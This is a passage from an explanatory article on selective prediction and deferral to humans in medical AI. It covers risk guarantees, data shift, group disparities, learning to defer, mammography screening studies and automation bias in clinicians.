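These numbers hold for a single threshold that the clinic fixed before looking at the labels. If it tries 13 thresholds and allows a 5% chance of a false claim at each, the chance of at least one false claim could be as high as 65%. Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm therefore tries few thresholds and divides δ among them. It sorts the held-out cases by confidence and starts with a threshold in the middle. If the bound there is below the target risk, it moves to a looser threshold, and otherwise to a stricter one, halving the remaining range each time. With 5,000 held-out cases this takes 13 steps, and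 the clinic then needs 554 accepted cases without an error, instead of 299, to claim an error rate of at most 1%. The clinic can also choose the threshold on half of its held-out data and count errors on the other half, where 299 accepted cases are enough again.

In their CIFAR-10 experiment, the network was 93.5% accurate. They chose thresholds on about 5,000 images with δ = 0.001 and checked them on 5,000 others. For a target risk of 1%, the system accepted 78.6% of the new images and got 0.92% of those wrong. For a target of 5%, it accepted 96.0% and got 4.9% wrong. The risk on the new images was below the target at all six settings.

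However, the paper's reported bounds look too tight. At the 1% target, the set used to choose the threshold had about 31 errors among some 3,900 accepted images, and the paper gives a bound of 0.99%. Its formula gives about 1.3% for a single threshold with δ = 0.001, and 1.5% after dividing δ by 13. Anyone who needs the guarantee should recompute the bound instead of relying on the published coverage figures.

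The guarantee makes no assumption about the uncertainty measure, so it holds even for a bad one. With a bad measure, however, the error rate is low enough at few thresholds or none. The quality of the ranking therefore determines how many cases the system can accept, while any claim about the error rate on those cases depends on the held-out labels.

A guarantee on the error rate can also be uninformative when one class is rare. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports that radiologists found cancer in 6.2 of every 1,000 women screened. A model that labelled every mammogram normal would be wrong about only 0.6% of the women, so it could meet a 1% target without rejecting any mammograms. The useful target is the share of cancers that the system misses. To show with 95% confidence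 that this share is at most 1%, a test would need 299 cancers with no misses, which would require labelled mammograms from about 48,000 women.

### When the data change

The calculation assumes that the held-out cases and the future cases are independent draws from the same source. Suppose that 90% of the accepted scans are easy, with an error rate of 0.5%, and 10% are hard, with an error rate of 5.5%. The overall risk is 1.0%. If the clinic opens a branch where 40% of the accepted scans are hard, the risk there is 2.5%, even though the model, the threshold and the error rate on each kind of scan haven't changed. The guarantee applies only to the old mix. A test that mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs can help in choosing a score, but it can restore the guarantee only if its mix matches the one the system will meet.

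*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports this problem with Google's mammography system. Researchers first tested the system on 115,973 past mammograms from five services of the British National Health Service, then ran it live at 12 sites on 9,266 cases without letting it affect anyone's care. The distribution of the data had shifted, and they had to set the threshold again. Running a system silently in this way can show that its threshold needs resetting before it makes any decisions.

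The software can also change while the patients stay the same. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compares two versions of a commercial system that scores each mammogram from 1 to 10. The older version gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers detected by screening, and the newer version to 93.5%. The same rule, such as "two radiologists read every mammogram with a score of 10", therefore selects different women after an update.

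The clinic can detect some shifts without labels by tracking how often the system rejects. If it expects to reject 20% of scans and rejects 260 of the next 1,000, the difference is nearly five standard errors, too large to be chance. A stable rejection rate is less informative, because the model may be making more mistakes at the same confidence. The clinic needs new labels to detect that. Hendrickx and colleagues note that standard evaluation assumes the test data represent the environment in which the model will run.

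### Gaps between groups

A limit on the overall risk of accepted cases can allow a much higher risk for some of them. If a group makes up 5% of the accepted cases and the model is wrong on 15% of that group, the overall risk is still 1% if the model is wrong on 0.26% of the rest.

Rejection can widen such gaps. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in which models are known to rely on misleading cues. One task was to detect fluid around the lungs, which doctors often treat with a chest tube. A model can therefore learn to look for the tube and miss patients who have fluid but no tube, and who may still need treatment.

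Rejecting inputs raised average accuracy on all five datasets. On MultiNLI, where the task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, rejecting half the inputs raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the task was to identify hair colour in photographs of faces, the worst group's accuracy fell as the system rejected more. Results for the worst group were mixed on the other three datasets, including the X-rays. Monte Carlo dropout gave similar results to softmax confidence, so the problem isn't specific to one score.

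They explain this with the margin of a prediction, which is its confidence if it is right and the negative of its confidence if it is wrong. A system that rejects predictions with confidence below 1 removes every margin between −1 and 1. The table shows the effect on three groups whose margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and means of 1, 0.25 and −0.25.

| Mean margin | Accuracy with no rejection | Share accepted | Accuracy of the accepted predictions |
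|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 52% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 60% | 33% | 68% |
| −0.25 | 40% | 33% | 32% |

Rejection helps the first group most and hurts the third, because most of the third group's confident predictions are wrong. Jones and colleagues prove that for symmetric margin distributions with a certain regular shape, the accuracy without rejection determines whether rejection helps or hurts. Real margin distributions are less regular, which is why some of the paper's accuracy curves rise and then fall.

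They also compared each system with an imaginary one that accepts the same number of right and wrong predictions but spreads them over the groups at random. The real systems did substantially worse for the worst group. The comparison is demanding because building the imaginary system would require knowing the labels, but it shows that the loss comes from the group's confidence scores as well as its low starting accuracy.

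One remedy is to train the model so that its accuracy is similar across groups before any rejection. With models trained this way, rejection improved accuracy for every group. This training requires a group label for each example, which hospitals often don't record.

Later work also raises the concern that some groups may get fewer predictions. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that uncertainty is often concentrated in under-represented groups, so a rule that hides uncertain predictions sends more of their members to a human decision-maker. Whether this harms them depends on whether they get, for example, a careful second look or a six-week wait. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* also warns of strategic abstention, in which an institution uses uncertainty as an excuse not to serve people it would rather avoid.

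*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) criticises research on fair abstention for checking only broad groups and relying on confidence thresholds. It proposes abstaining only when the data contain enough evidence to rule out both possible predictions for a subgroup. This avoids penalising a subgroup merely for being small, but a small subgroup may keep receiving unreliable predictions because there is too little evidence to rule out either one.

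A rejection test should therefore report each group's risk and coverage at the threshold the system will use. Supporting a claim that the risk is below 1% in every group takes about 300 error-free accepted cases from each.

### The person's error counts too

Abstaining removes a case from the calculation, but when a system defers, somebody still has to decide. Suppose a model handles 100 cases and a person has time for ten. The cases fall into three groups:

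- Group X has 10 cases. The model is wrong on half of them, and so is the person.
- Group Y has 10 cases. The model is wrong on 30% and the person on 5%.
- The model is wrong on 5% of the other 80.

| Deferred | Accuracy on the cases the model keeps | Expected model errors | Expected human errors | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0% | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Group X | 92.2% | 7 | 5 | 12 |
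| Group Y | 90.0% | 9 | 0.5 | 9.5 |

Deferring X scores best on the rejection test because the model makes the most errors there. But deferring X uses all of the person's time and prevents no errors, while deferring Y prevents 2.5. The gain from deferring a case is the model's expected loss minus the person's. The system should defer the cases with the largest gain, provided the gain exceeds the cost of the person's time. Chow's rule is the special case in which every rejected input incurs the same fixed loss.

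Regret is often a better guide to the gain from deferring to a person than total uncertainty. If the person and the model have the same information, their unavoidable loss is the same, so the gain is the model's regret minus the person's. Asking someone else to look at an ambiguous photograph therefore won't help if the model already makes the best possible prediction. If the person has more information, such as a patient's history, they may be able to avoid some of the loss that the model could not.

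### Learning when to defer

One way to act on this is to train the system on the person's decisions as well as the correct labels. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel proposed this in 2017, partly to improve fairness. In 2020, Mozannar and Sontag gave a loss function for training a single model that both predicts and defers. Their loss is consistent, which means that with enough data, minimising it leads to the best combination of predicting and deferring.

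Such a system can still be overconfident on cases unlike those it learned from. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022) therefore added an uncertainty estimate in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*. When detecting fluid around the lungs from chest X-rays, the version with the estimate deferred 36% of patients to experts and the version without it deferred 69%. Both had an F1 score of 0.96.

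When several people are available, the system must also choose which one to ask. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests this with the human labels of CIFAR-10H, divided into three groups that each act as one expert. The researchers added noise to the labels so that each expert was reliable on only four of the ten classes, and added noise to the images to make the classifier's task harder. Asking an expert carried a penalty of 0.05, compared with 1 for an error, so it was worthwhile only if the expert's error rate was at least five percentage points lower than the classifier's. The algorithm learned to send images to the more suitable experts. The test is a fair check of the algorithm, but real specialists rarely differ as neatly as these experts did.

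All these methods need records of what people decided on the same cases, and those records can become outdated when staff or working conditions change.

### Deferral in breast screening

The largest tests of deferral come from mammography. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, used 1.2 million past examinations from eight German screening sites. Their system classified examinations below a lower threshold as normal and those above an upper threshold as suspicious. It deferred the rest to a radiologist, and for these the researchers used the decision a radiologist had made at the time.

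They chose the thresholds on validation data from six of the sites and tested the system on the other two, so the test involved a modest shift. On its own, the model was worse than a single radiologist, with a sensitivity (the share of cancers found) of 84.6% against 87.2% and a specificity (the share of healthy women correctly cleared) of 91.3% against 93.4%. Together, the model and the radiologist had a sensitivity 2.6 points higher and a specificity 1.0 point higher than the radiologist alone, and the model correctly cleared 63.0% of examinations without a reader. A model that is worse than a radiologist overall can therefore still improve the combined result, as long as it is better on the cases it decides itself.

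The result comes from a simulation that assumes radiologists would accept the model's confident classifications. The data included only cancers that screening had found, so cancers that every reader missed were not counted as errors for either side. Vara, the company that makes the system, funded the study.

CoDoC, a similar system that Dvijotham and colleagues proposed in 2023, uses a model's confidence score to decide whether to rely on the model or the clinician. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* applied the idea to liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis and the model at recognising early scarring, and the combined system reduced the need for radiologists by 74% to 92%. These results also come from recorded cases.

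Eisemann and colleagues then studied a version of Leibig's system in routine use, with 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites. The software marked 56.7% of examinations as normal, but radiologists still read all of them. It also had a "safety net" that alerted radiologists when they judged an examination unsuspicious but the model rated it suspicious with high confidence. After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% interval 5.7% to 30.8%), and they recalled slightly fewer women for further tests.

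The safety net probably accounts for most of the extra cancers detected. Radiologists found 204 cancers after accepting its alerts, or 0.8 per 1,000 women in the AI group, although a second reader might have caught some of these anyway. More than half of the increase consisted of ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into surrounding tissue. Detection of invasive cancers rose by 7.8%, with an interval that includes zero. The study was not randomised, and radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software. The model marked more examinations as normal in the AI group than in the control group (59.4% against 53.3%), so the comparison depends on how well the adjustment worked.

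The study contains better evidence about the examinations that would be left to the model. Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations marked as normal in the AI group, about one in 7,700. If nobody had read these examinations, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls 15.0% lower. But the radiologists could see the "normal" mark and spent a median of 16 seconds on those examinations, compared with 30 seconds on unclassified ones. The mark may have reassured them into missing some cancers that the model had also missed.

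The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, one radiologist read each examination that the AI scored from 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10, so none went unread. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that an interim analysis of 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* summarises later results, in which detection was 29% higher and the reading workload 44% lower with AI.

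That position paper also reports 12% fewer interval cancers (those that appear between screening rounds). The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was no worse on this outcome, and the reduction was not statistically significant. This is still important evidence because interval cancers include those that both the model and the radiologists missed, which Leibig and colleagues could not count. But the trial doesn't isolate the effect of deferral, because the software also gave the radiologists decision support, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*. The extra cancers may have been found because of that help rather than how the software divided the work.

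### How people respond when a model abstains

Simulations of deferral usually combine a model's predictions with decisions that people made earlier, on their own. This assumes that people decide the same way when they know a model has passed them a case.

Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, tested the assumption with photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. The model's task was to detect whether an animal was present, and it deferred about 1% of the images. They showed 80 of the deferred images to each of 198 people. With each image, participants saw the model's prediction, a message that the model had deferred, both or neither.

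Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when they learned only that the model had deferred. The researchers suggest that people concentrated harder because they expected a difficult image. Seeing the model's prediction lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8% on average. It lowered accuracy most when the prediction was wrong and participants weren't told that the model had deferred. They were then right only 41.9% of the time, worse than guessing.

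Individual volunteers were right on 96.1% of the images used to choose the deferral rule. On the 80 deferred images, they were right on 66.3% of those that the model got right and only 50.5% of those it got wrong. These figures are hard to compare directly with the 96.1%, because the researchers had selected the 80 images so that the model was wrong on half of them, but people clearly found the deferred images much harder than usual. Many deferred images were therefore like group X, and a simulation that used people's average accuracy would have greatly overestimated the benefit of asking them.

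Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, ran a similar test with 259 clinicians. Each read nine descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat them for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. A patient could have any combination of the three. The first three cases came without AI predictions. For the other six, one group of clinicians saw all of the model's predictions, and the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of some of them. Using the known diagnoses, the researchers hid every wrong prediction, plus enough correct ones to make up 11% of the hidden predictions.

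| Decisions on the conditions with predictions chosen for hiding | Accuracy | Unneeded treatments (false-positive rate) | Missed treatments (false-negative rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Predictions hidden, clinician told of deferral | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but none of the extra missed ones. The clinicians had to confirm beforehand that a deferral implied nothing about the patient, but some may still have taken it as a sign that the condition was absent. Or the conditions with visible predictions may have come to mind more easily, and the clinicians may have paid less attention to the others. This can't happen when there is only one question, as in the animal study, which may be why the two studies' results differ.

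The difference in accuracy between 62% and 55% was not statistically significant, but the rise in missed treatments was. Clinicians always did the cases without AI first, so tiredness or practice could have influenced comparisons with those cases. The comparison between the two AI groups doesn't have this problem, because clinicians were assigned to them at random. In an exploratory analysis, missed treatments rose by 13 points among clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among those who had. Experience with these tools may help, but the clinicians who had it were also older and more often physicians, so something else could explain the difference.

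A deferral calculation should therefore use the error rate of people who receive the real cases with the real message. In the 100-case example, deferring group Y prevents 2.5 errors if the person is wrong on 5% of those cases. If the message raises that rate by 11 percentage points, as it did for missed treatments, deferral prevents only 1.4 errors. A team can measure the message's effect before launch by giving staff a sample of the cases the system would reject, half with the message and half without, and comparing how often each kind of error occurs.
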